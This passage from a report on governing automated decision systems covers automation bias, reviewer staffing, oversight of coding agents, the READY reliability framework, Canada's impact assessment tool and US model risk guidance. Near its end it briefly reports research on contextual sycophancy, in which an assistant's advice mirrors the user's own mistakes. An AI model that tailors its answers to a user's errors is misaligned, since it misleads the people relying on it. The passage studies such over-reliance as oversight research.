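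Crowd workers are a weak substitute for judges in studies of risk assessments. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) warns that they are not representative of experts, and that they only make predictions, while experts make decisions. A later experiment addressed the second problem by having 2,140 lay participants make simulated government decisions. In the pretrial setting, seeing a risk score made participants more sensitive to risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In a setting about government loans, it made them more cautious and reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. The score could affect decisions even when participants did not copy it, because it changed how much weight they gave to risk. This is evidence against expecting reviewers to supply the considerations that a model leaves out.

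Automation bias does not appear in every experiment. Researchers asked people to assess teachers using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm, but they tended to follow a prediction of poor performance from either source when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. This pattern did not appear when they repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

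An average override rate cannot reveal selective adherence. To detect it, an agency has to compare how often reviewers override the same score for different groups, and then check whether the reviewers or the scores were right.

### Police, judges and child welfare staff

Evidence from real workplaces shows that people sometimes trust algorithms too much and sometimes override them badly. Green reports that police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often depart from risk scores, typically in harmful ways. In several jurisdictions they frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

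Human review appears to have worked better in child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years, and staff use the score when deciding which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. According to Green, De-Arteaga and colleagues evaluated the tool in 2020 and found that staff were able to override many of its errors. This may be because staff have the report itself as well as the score, but that is only a guess. Green also cites contrary evidence that wrong outputs make experts' judgements worse, but the Allegheny case still shows that reviewers sometimes catch errors.

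### Good overrides and bad ones

A reviewer can correct the system's mistakes and can also spoil its correct decisions. Let *p* be the share of cases the system gets wrong, *h* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct outputs removes 60 errors and adds 45, so 85 wrong decisions remain. If the vendor improves the system until it gets only 40 cases wrong, the same reviewer removes 24 errors and adds 48. That leaves 64 wrong decisions, more than the system would have made alone.

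| | Wrong without review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong after review | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 | 10.5% |
| Improved system | 40 | 24 | 48 | 64 | 7.2% |

Human review becomes harder to justify as the system gets better, unless the reviewer also gets more careful about when to intervene. But this assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If a wrong refusal does far more harm than a wrong approval, a reviewer who mostly corrects refusals may still be worth having.

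An organisation cannot learn any of this from the override rate alone. Green found guidance from European and British data protection bodies warning that a process in which people agree with the algorithm too often should count as solely automated. A low override rate is a sensible warning sign, but a target rate would be harmful because a reviewer could meet it by rejecting every tenth case at random. To learn whether overrides help, the organisation needs planted errors or fresh decisions on a sample of cases, as described earlier.

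### How many reviewers it takes

If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and a proper review takes six minutes, reviewing every decision would take 1,000 hours a day. That would require 125 people each reviewing for a full eight hours, with no allowance for breaks, meetings, training or sick leave.

Suppose an agency's 25 reviewers have a total of 200 hours for 10,000 cases. They can spend 72 seconds on every case, or spend six minutes on each of 2,000 cases and let the other 8,000 go through without review. Reviewers can't find a missing payslip in 72 seconds, so under the first option they would mostly confirm what the system had produced. That option is still tempting because the agency could describe it to the public as human review of every decision. The second option is usually better if the system can identify its doubtful cases. The agency should also use some of the 2,000 reviews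 for a random sample, to catch mistakes the system made with high confidence.

Staying attentive is hard even with six minutes for each case. At that pace, a reviewer reads 80 files a day. If the system gets 1% of them wrong, the reviewer sees an error less than once a day and otherwise agrees with the system. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can worsen the problem by rewarding quick acceptance. Planting known errors in the queue would at least give reviewers more errors to find.

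An organisation can check its own reviews by using its logs to compare how long each file was open with how long its documents take to read. A few short reviews prove little, because some cases are obvious. If nearly all reviews are shorter than the reading time, the organisation has too few reviewers for the work it claims they do.

### Does a duty to review give false security?

Green collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of risk assessment in the United States. He sorted them by their main principle. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

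He argues that none of the three approaches has good evidence behind it. Under the letter of the law, an organisation can avoid a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. Most courts that use risk scores already give judges discretion, and judges' overrides have often made outcomes worse.

The documents that require meaningful input generally expect a reviewer to be free to disagree, to understand the algorithm and to weigh all the relevant information. Explanations and transparency are the usual ways to help reviewers understand the algorithm. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which transparency made them worse at detecting a model's errors. Automation bias prevents reviewers from weighing all the information, and he cites evidence that it persists even after people are trained and explicitly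 told to verify.

His second argument is that the policies protect bad systems from criticism. Once a reviewer is in place, officials can answer any complaint about accuracy by pointing to the reviewer, who may then take the blame for errors. Green's example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about a risk score called COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and upheld the sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the score is useless unless it improves sentencing, which it can do only by changing some sentences. He says officials who do not trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. He would require agencies to justify an algorithm publicly, with evidence for any planned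 review, before they adopt it.

Governments have continued to require human review. The EU's AI Act was a proposal when Green wrote, and the adopted version requires people to oversee high-risk systems.

The reply to Green is that review works under some conditions, and that organisations can create those conditions and measure the result. He partly accepts this. He calls how well oversight can work an open empirical question, and names some promising designs, such as tools that support a decision without recommending one. His doubts come from an old problem in automation research. Organisations adopt a system because it predicts better than their staff, then ask those staff to check its predictions, which is harder than predicting unaided.

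That problem is most serious when the reviewer has the same data as the system and must make the same prediction. It is much less serious when the reviewer can do something different, such as telephone the claimant or open a document the system never received. Green's evidence is therefore a strong reason to reject review as a formality that makes any system acceptable, but a weaker reason to remove a reviewer who has new information and whose corrections have been counted. Few of the policies he surveyed would help an agency determine whether its own review is a formality or is of this second kind.

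### Approving the actions of AI agents

An agent that takes many steps gives a reviewer more to check than a single score does. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 who regularly used software agents to write code. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers' habits are informative because they were experienced users with good reason to understand what agents get wrong, although writing code differs from deciding a benefit claim.

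The developers did four kinds of oversight work. Before starting, they set limits, for example by listing files the agent must never delete. They then planned the task with the agent, often breaking it into small pieces. They could also watch the agent while it worked, though they rarely did, and they reviewed the results afterwards. When they spotted a problem partway through, some found that correcting the agent was unreliable and that it was better to start again.

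The developers found the results hard to review because they hadn't written the code themselves and had to reread everything after each new attempt by the agent. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts the developers used. They took the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was right. They skimmed outputs and summaries for signs of trouble. They also tended to trust the agent in unfamiliar areas, where they were least able to spot a mistake.

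Similar shortcuts would be risky in a benefit agency. A caseworker might approve an agent's plan to "confirm residence and draft a letter" without noticing that the agent then opened the record of a different person with the same name. Developers have automated tests that run the code, but there is usually no equivalent test for whether a family has left the country.

The researchers acknowledge that their participants were heavy users in well-resourced companies and mostly gave agents small tasks. They expect less experienced people to find oversight harder. Longer tasks would also make skimming less reliable and live monitoring more important. For systems in which several agents interact, Gaube and colleagues doubt that real-time oversight is always feasible.

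It makes more sense to require human approval only for actions that harm someone or that nobody can easily undo, such as stopping a payment, than to require it for every action. The approver should see the record the agent relied on beside the action it proposes. The permission limits described earlier can handle the other actions. If a person had to approve every action, an agent that takes 12 steps on each of 500 claims a day would generate 6,000 requests a day, which would take 100 hours to review at one minute each. People who face that many requests are likely to approve them without checking.

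### Measuring how often reviewers succeed

Organisations seldom know how often their reviewers are right, though any claim about the combined reliability of people and software depends on it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, make that rate an explicit part of deciding whether an agent is fit for use. They work at Scale AI, an AI vendor, and READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. In their main example, the agent states its confidence in each finished case, and the organisation refers those below a threshold to a person. If *c* is the share of cases it accepts, *a* the agent's accuracy on those cases, and *r* the reviewers' success rate on the rest, then

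reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *r*.

Chatrath and colleagues applied this to 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audit cases. In a typical case, the agent searches an intensive care patient's record to determine whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of the cases used to set the thresholds and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76% on new cases, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. With 10,000 cases a day and six minutes for each review, GPT-5.4 would need 49 reviewers and Sonnet 5 would need 37.

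Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would succeed on 90% of the referred cases, rather than having people review them. Every agent was less accurate than that on the cases it kept, so no combination of agent and reviewer could exceed 90%, however many cases went to review.

They also calculated the lowest reviewer success rate at which each system would still qualify. It was 67.7% for Sonnet 5, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 89.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna. If the real reviewers were right 85% of the time, Luna would fail and the other two would pass. GLM-5.2 would not have qualified at the chosen threshold even with perfect reviewers, because only 10.9% of cases reached them.

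An organisation can also use the framework to measure the reviewers' success rate. Suppose it mixes 200 cases with known answers into the reviewers' normal work, and they decide 180 correctly. The observed rate is 90%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86% (the lower limit at 95% confidence). Chatrath and colleagues recommend using the lower figure to be cautious. With that figure, Sonnet 5 would still qualify and Luna would not.

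The test cases should come from those the agent would refer to reviewers. The reviewers should not know which cases are tests, and should have the same time and documents as usual. A new version of the agent may refer different cases, so the organisation would have to measure the rate again.

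## Inventories, impact assessments, validation and approval

Testing reviewers with planted cases takes staff time, and a department keen to launch a system will be tempted to skip it, so someone must be able to refuse approval. Organisations create that power through procedures that cover a system from proposal to withdrawal, with a record at each step. The table shows one workable arrangement, though organisations divide the roles differently.

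| Step | Record | Who can refuse or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Owner, purpose, vendor and data sources | IT staff, by denying data to unlisted systems |
| Risk tiering | Tier, with reasons | Risk staff outside the project |
| Impact assessment | Who may be harmed, and planned safeguards | The senior official who signs it |
| Validation | Tests, limitations and required repairs | The validator, if managers grant that power |
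| Approval | Permitted use, conditions and expiry date | A senior executive or board |
| Change control | What changed, and the new test results | Whoever approved the original |
| Incident reporting | Complaints, failures and repairs | A manager who can suspend the system |
| Retirement | Reason, open cases and archived versions | Legal staff, by blocking deletion |

Banks have the most developed procedures, because a faulty model can cost them a lot of money and their supervisors have long given guidance on the subject. In April 2026, three US regulators (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) replaced their main text, SR 11-7 of 2011, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines "model risk" as the potential for adverse financial consequences from using models.

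### Finding the systems

An organisation can't assess a system it does not know it has. Jonk and Iren (2021), in *Governance and Communication of Algorithmic Decision Making*, interviewed 12 officials in eight Dutch municipal organisations. They learned that some departments may already use data science "under the radar", often with outside companies, and that some municipalities did not realise that software they had bought contained such algorithms. Nouws (2026), in *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, a dissertation on how Dutch public bodies design algorithmic systems, followed 13 organisations that were writing common rules and that also found it hard to list all their algorithms. Asking departments to volunteer entries is therefore not enough, and an organisation could also go through its software invoices and check which programs connect to its case files.

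Even a long inventory can omit an important system. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined all 409 entries in Canada's federal AI register and did not find Chinook, a tool the immigration department uses in processing visa, study and work permit applications. The register may list it under another name, but an applicant who has heard of Chinook would not know where to look.

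The definition of a system also determines what the inventory contains. The US regulators count only complex quantitative methods as models, which excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) suggests that banks reassess their inventories, since some tools may no longer need to be treated fully as models. A rule that rejects every applicant whose address the bank cannot verify could then go unvalidated.

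The regulators also want an inventory to help banks understand aggregate risk, which comes from connections between models or from shared data, assumptions and methods. For example, a bank's loan, card limit and fraud models might all read the same credit file. One false record of a missed payment could then lead the bank to refuse a customer a loan, reduce her card limit and check her for fraud. Each model might pass its own validation, so the bank would see the shared weakness only if the inventory recorded where each model gets its data.

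### Sorting systems by risk

Under SR 26-2, a bank judges a model's inherent risk from factors such as its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. It then considers materiality, which combines exposure (how much the output matters to business decisions, measured for example by the size of the loan portfolio) with purpose. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier. More material models need more rigorous oversight. The bank may only need to list an immaterial model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

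Ranking models by portfolio size measures risk to the bank. A model for small emergency loans might cover 0.1% of a bank's lending and so rank as immaterial, though a wrong refusal could leave a customer unable to pay the rent. A benefit agency adapting this method would have to replace portfolio size with the number of people affected, how badly an error hurts them and whether anyone can reverse the harm.

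### Canada's impact assessment

Canadian federal departments sort systems partly by their effects on people. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions carry up to 169 points: 55 for the data, 52 for the impact on people and the environment, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. Subjects of the impact questions include rights, health, income and how long a decision's effects last. The mitigation questions carry up to 77 points and cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy.

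A system's score is its risk points as a percentage of 169. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. The result places the system in one of four levels, which determine the department's duties. The table lists some of these duties from the 2023 version of the Government of Canada's directive, which the government has since amended.

| Level | Score | Final decision | Staff training | Approval to operate |
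|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | May be automatic | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | May be automatic | Documentation | None |
| III | 51–75% | Human | Documentation and courses | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Human | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board |

Suppose a benefits system has 95 risk points, or 56%, which puts it in Level III. With 61 mitigation points (79%), it stays there. With 62 points (80.5%), the deduction applies and lowers the risk score to 80.75 points, or 48%, which puts the system in Level II. The extra point removes the requirements for a human decision, training courses and the deputy head's approval. Rewarding safeguards is sensible, but a department close to the line has a strong reason to rate its own safeguards generously.

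Another odd effect of the weighting is that a system with the maximum score for impact and type of decision, and no points elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%, and fall in Level II. Real systems that affect people so severely would usually also get points for using personal data or serving vulnerable groups, but a simple system with clean data could do serious harm without reaching Level III.

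A system can also be placed in a lower level because the department lacks information about it. The Government of Canada tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. If the department in the example could not answer questions worth 12 of its 95 points, its score would fall to 83, or 49%, and the system would be in Level II even if it had no safeguards. Giving unknown risks the highest score would encourage departments to find the answers.

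Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, when they publish the final results. From Level II upwards they must also either publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal or consult qualified experts, at least one at Levels II and III and at least two at Level IV. Experts may be contractors or come from another public body, a university or a non-governmental organisation. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch, so an expert who thinks the system is unsafe can embarrass the department, but the directive does not require the expert's agreement for the launch to go ahead.

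### The compliance record

Public evidence of compliance is thin. Western News (2024) reported that departments had published only 18 assessments since the government introduced the directive in 2019. Das and colleagues found few completed assessments in the register and cited another study in which only 4% of 303 automated tools (about 12) had a publicly available government assessment.

These figures do not give a rate of non-compliance. The directive covers systems in production that make or support administrative decisions and were developed or bought by departments after April 2020. The register also includes translation and search tools, and 44% of its entries are still in development. The directive therefore doesn't apply to some unassessed systems, but outsiders can't tell how many without a list of the systems it covers.

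The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set a goal of increasing and verifying compliance. The Secretariat proposed that a senior official approve each impact assessment and, before launch, sign a report confirming that the system met the directive. It also proposed publishing a yearly summary of these reports. The current instructions for the questionnaire require departments to approve their assessments when they review them. A signature makes it harder for the official to claim ignorance later, though the answers in the assessment may still be wrong.

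### Validation and effective challenge

An impact assessment identifies whom a system might harm, while validation tests whether the system works. The US guidance divides validation into three parts. Validators first examine the model's conceptual soundness, meaning its design, assumptions and choice of data. They then compare its outputs with real outcomes. After launch, monitoring shows whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

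Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. Suppose a model predicts that 200 of 5,000 borrowers will default, and 330 do. The bank should find out why, and may need to recalibrate or rebuild the model. But it learns nothing this way about the applicants it refused, unless it lends to a small random sample of those just below the cut-off and accepts that some will default.

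Validation also depends on what the regulators call effective challenge, which is critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get faults corrected. An analyst who discovers that a model misjudges self-employed applicants lacks that standing if the sales director can launch the model uncorrected.

The 2011 text gave validators more specific protection. According to Orrick, it covered separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers in detail. The 2026 version says that the quality of validation depends on rigour and effectiveness "rather than on organizational structure". It still calls for sufficient independence and mentions conflicts of interest between developers and validators, but lets banks decide how to address both.

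The regulators' view is reasonable, because a separate department can also validate superficially. But a supervisor can check a reporting line in minutes, whereas judging rigour means redoing some of the validation. A validator whose bonus depends on launch dates also has a reason to overlook problems. Dropping the detail makes the guidance more flexible, but probably makes weak validation harder to detect.

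The new text also has less force, because the regulators state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. But a validator inside a bank can no longer win an argument just by warning that examiners will object to departing from the guidance.

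It is also aimed at fewer banks. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to those with more than $30 billion in assets, up from an earlier threshold of $1 billion. Smaller banks may still need it if their models are numerous, complex or used for unusual business. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them novel and rapidly evolving. Banks must use their general risk management to choose controls for these. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI. It also withdraws the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, the kind of model most likely to decide whether someone gets a loan.

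### Models from vendors

Even when a vendor keeps its code, data or methods secret, US regulators expect a bank to understand the design, development data and performance of a model it buys. They also expect the bank to have the model validated, internally or by an outside party, and to compare its results with outcomes. The bank can make that comparison without seeing the code. If the model predicts a 4% default rate and the bank sees 7%, the bank has reason to question the model.

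An organisation has most influence over a vendor before it signs the contract. Canada's directive requires the government to keep the right to access and test proprietary systems for audits, investigations and court cases, and to let outside parties review them. The Dutch organisations that Nouws studied wrote standard conditions that oblige vendors to supply information needed for audits, which public bodies had often been unable to get before. But the conditions mostly cover information. They set few quality requirements and give little detail on who is responsible if the system does unexpected harm. Jonk and Iren also found cooperation with outside parties that involved no purchase, so even ordinary procurement checks did not apply.

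### Approval with conditions

An approval should name the model version and its permitted use, because a sound model can give bad results when used for a different purpose. It can also impose conditions. US banks generally validate a model before using it, but regulators accept that an urgent business need may justify using it sooner. In that case, they expect the bank to tell those involved about the model's limitations and to consider controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

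A bank might approve an unvalidated fraud model for three months, limit it to 500 cases a week and require a person to confirm every refusal. The approval should expire automatically, because otherwise the model stays in use until someone decides to stop it, and busy managers can postpone that decision indefinitely.

### Changes, incidents and retirement

Change control prevents staff from getting approval for one system and running another. The Government of Canada requires a new impact assessment for significant modifications to a system, but not for security patches or for moving an unchanged system to a different host. The hard cases are small technical changes with large effects. In the earlier example of benefit advances, lowering one threshold tripled the number of honest people flagged. A useful rule would require new tests whenever a change could alter decisions, however little code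 it involves.

HMRC expanded its Child Benefit checks without the payroll check used in the pilot, so the pilot's results no longer applied to the process that families faced. A change procedure would have required someone to estimate how many more families would lose payments, and given someone outside the project the chance to reject the change.

Through incident reporting, the people who can repair a system learn about its problems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and use them to find and correct faults. Ordinary appeals are poor at exposing faults in the system. Nouws found that Dutch objection procedures concentrate on errors in individual cases and may miss structural ones that require a redesign. A shared log with a standard code for the cause of each error would show when several officials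 had reversed refusals because of the same faulty rule.

Organisations need a procedure for retiring systems because people can challenge old decisions after the software is gone. The organisation should transfer open cases, archive each version it used and record why it stopped using the system. Canada's directive requires departments to keep every released version of proprietary components. Nouws suggests that listing discarded systems in a register could also help organisations learn from failed projects.

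### Do the procedures change systems?

Documents are easy to count, so organisations can mistake them for results. Das and colleagues found that entries in the Canadian register concentrate on technical capabilities and efficiency. Many omit any mention of uncertainty, and few describe how staff learn to interpret a system's output. They warn that such disclosure can turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise". They studied the descriptions, not the systems, so a department with a poor entry may still have good controls.

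Jonk and Iren's interviews with Dutch municipalities mostly describe organisations without formal procedures. One department developed data products and another used them, and neither had formal rules for governing them. Responsibility was generally unclear, and senior managers tended to become involved after problems had attracted public or political attention. One municipality with a working system described years of trial and error and improvised repairs. The sample was small and came from municipalities already interested in data analysis, so less interested ones may well have had even fewer procedures. The interviews provide good reasons to adopt formal procedures but can't establish whether they work.

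Nouws comes closer to showing an effect, because the 13 organisations introduced new instruments: a governance framework, a standard for algorithm registers, conditions for vendors and instructions for staff who handle objections. Several organisations later used the framework, and some added the vendor conditions to their procurement policies. One leader of a data science team welcomed clear limits because they left room to be creative within them. These changes affected how people work, but Nouws judged the instruments by whether they gave the public insight and influence, and did not count wrong decisions before and after their introduction.

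Nouws found that policy staff often acted as clients and technical staff as suppliers, even within one organisation, and that designers disregarded the expertise of non-technical colleagues. The new framework kept this division. An impact assessment can easily fail in such an organisation. For example, a policy officer may write that caseworkers will check every refusal, while the developers build a screen that does not show the documents caseworkers would need.

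Procedures can stop a system when a real decision depends on the test. Amsterdam, for example, scrapped Smart Check after its live pilot. An organisation could check whether its own procedures have an effect by recording what each assessment and validation changed, such as a threshold, a data source or a launch date. If 50 assessments in a row changed nothing, it is more likely that the assessments were a formality than that all 50 systems were sound from the start.

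### Cost and delay

The main objection to these procedures is that they are expensive and slow. Orrick reports that the 2011 guidance led banks to invest heavily in compliance, and that examiners and banks applied it more rigidly than the regulators intended, especially at small banks. The Dutch municipalities wanted national rules but worried about the administrative burden.

Delay can also hurt the people the procedures are meant to protect. One municipality told Jonk and Iren that its welfare fraud system had cut staff time by 95% while finding about as many cases as before. It also said 95% of clients no longer had to send in forms and bank statements. If those figures are right, each month of delay would have meant another month of unnecessary paperwork for nearly all clients.

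The usual way to limit the work of validation is to scale the effort to each system's risk. Suppose an organisation has 200 systems and a full validation takes 15 working days. Validating all of them fully would take 3,000 days. If it instead spends 15 days on each of 20 high-risk systems, four days on each of 60 medium-risk ones and half a day on each of the remaining 120, the total falls to 600 days.

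Tiered validation works only if systems are in the right tiers. The project team usually knows the system best, but it also gains most from a low tier, and a system placed too low gets too little scrutiny for anyone to discover the mistake. Someone outside the project should therefore confirm the tier. The organisation could also fully validate six of its 120 low-risk systems, chosen at random each year, to check whether the low tier contains systems that belong higher up. That would add 87 days.

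## Training and education as a control

Validators need to know what faults to look for in a model, and officials need to understand whom a system could hurt to place it in the right risk tier. Organisations use training to give people this knowledge. But training works as a control only if it changes how people handle individual cases, and experiments suggest that changing behaviour is much harder than teaching people facts about automation.

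### How training could prevent a wrong decision

Caseworkers can correct a wrong flag only if they notice that something in the file does not fit, understand that the system can make this kind of mistake, know that they may override the flag, and are willing to do so. Practice on real files can help them notice errors, and a session on the system's training data can show them its weak points. One clear instruction may be enough to tell them that they may override a flag. Training probably does least for their willingness, which depends more on how managers treated the last person who overrode one.

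Suppose reviewers notice 50% of a system's errors and override 60% of those they notice, so they correct 30% of all errors. A course that raises the share they notice to 70% raises the share they correct to 42%. If managers instead stop requiring a supervisor's approval for overrides, and reviewers then override 90% of the errors they notice, they correct 45%.

### What each group needs to be able to do

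| Group | Needs to be able to | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Spot a wrong output, find evidence against it and override it | Planted errors in the normal queue |
| Developers | Turn a legal rule into code and explain where the data mislead | Awkward cases written by experienced caseworkers |
| Managers and boards | Ask for error rates, understand them and suspend a system | A rehearsed incident with realistic figures |
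| Auditors | Draw their own sample and reconstruct decisions from logs | An archived system with a known fault |
| People subject to decisions | Recognise an automated decision, find the wrong fact and object in time | Recent applicants explain what a letter tells them to do |

Board members need to recognise a misleading number, but they don't need to write code. Suppose a vendor tells a board that its fraud model is 98% accurate. If 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, a model that never flags a claim is also 98% accurate. A competent director would ask how many fraudulent claims the model misses and what share of its flags are wrong.

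An auditor who cannot read the logs can only check that the right documents exist. In the earlier example of a disability payment coded as income, an auditor would have to trace the calculation and know that the law excludes the payment from income. Few people have both skills, so an audit team may need a programmer and a benefits lawyer.

Agencies educate applicants mainly through the decision letter, which should name the facts behind the decision and explain how to correct them. Someone facing eviction may still not read it closely. Training welfare advisers and union representatives probably helps more people, because each sees many cases and may notice when several clients receive the same unexplained refusal.

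### Knowing that a system makes mistakes

People can know that an automated aid is unreliable and still follow it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a flight simulator. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. They knew that it made mistakes and that their gauges never did. They also underestimated its accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. Yet on average they followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on the same screen.

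*Misplaced Trust* (2020) reports a similar gap in an online study of machine learning. People followed wrong recommendations even when they could usually do the task unaided, had information showing that the system's confidence was very low, and had the expertise to understand it.

A quiz at the end of a course is weak evidence that staff will catch errors, and their own confidence may be even weaker evidence. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did.

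### Teaching people about automation bias

Training can reduce some of these errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a second simulator experiment in 2000, which Skitka's report describes in detail. They divided 144 students into 48 two-person crews and 48 people working alone. They told some participants that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and others that they must. A third group also learned about automation bias, the two kinds of error it causes and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

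Participants who learned about the bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those told they must check and 3.84 for those told they could check. This was about a third fewer than with the ordinary training, but they still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Learning about the bias had no effect on how often people missed events that the aid failed to announce. The "Verify" prompt had no effect on either kind of error.

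Two-person crews did no better than people working alone. That is discouraging for an agency that relies on a second reader, but the second crew member also had a stack of multiplication problems to do. A reader who could concentrate on checking might catch more.

### Practising with a system that fails

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people learn more from experiencing failures than from hearing about them. They trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life support with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, it missed two of the ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the others.

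In the test that followed, 80% of the students who had only received the warning overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, compared with 18% of those who had already experienced misses. For the second missed fault, the figures were 22% and 18%, probably because the warned group had learned from the first. Caseworkers rarely learn this way on the job because nobody tells them about the cases a system wrongly failed to flag.

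The benefit did not carry over to another kind of failure. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the readings they needed to prove it wrong. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which wrong diagnoses during training made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them more watchful when the aid was silent. The groups were tiny, but together the experiments suggest that practice with one kind of failure does not prepare people for the other. An agency should therefore let reviewers practise both on honest claims that the system flagged and on faulty ones that it passed.

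The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, even among experts. That is right if "prevent" means eliminate, but a day of training could still be worthwhile if it cut errors by a third.

### Short courses on AI

Reading about AI seems to do little to stop people from following its wrong advice. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), researchers randomly assigned some high school seniors to read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and its proper use. All the students then solved maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT that was wrong half the time. They adopted the wrong advice in 52.1% of cases, and reading the text did not significantly reduce that rate. According to a University of Warwick summary, students who read the text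 also ignored correct advice more often.

General warnings can have the same side effect. Peters and Scharlau asked people to classify geometric shapes with advice from an AI system that got worse over time. Telling them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from the German research centre TRR 318.

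When a system is usually right, training that makes reviewers more sceptical can cause more errors than it prevents. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a course raises the share of those errors that reviewers correct from 40% to 50%. This prevents five wrong decisions. If the course also raises the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly override from 2% to 4%, it adds 19 wrong decisions.

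A more practical course had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop where they predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt. Two days later, all the pupils worked on science problems using a chatbot and suggested prompts, some of which left out necessary information. The workshop group accepted 51.5% of these incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other group. After accepting one, the workshop group asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. The workshop group's final answers were also modestly better.

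Pupils' answers to questionnaires about their use of AI did not reliably predict how well they did, which is another reason to test staff on cases. But Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the classes may have differed from the start, and two days is too short to show whether the habits last. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) reports that another literacy course had no significant effect on accuracy in a survival ranking exercise. People who made more mistakes in their first ranking also received advice with more mistakes from the assistant. Caseworkers who want a second opinion from a chatbot would be wise to ask for it before sharing their own.

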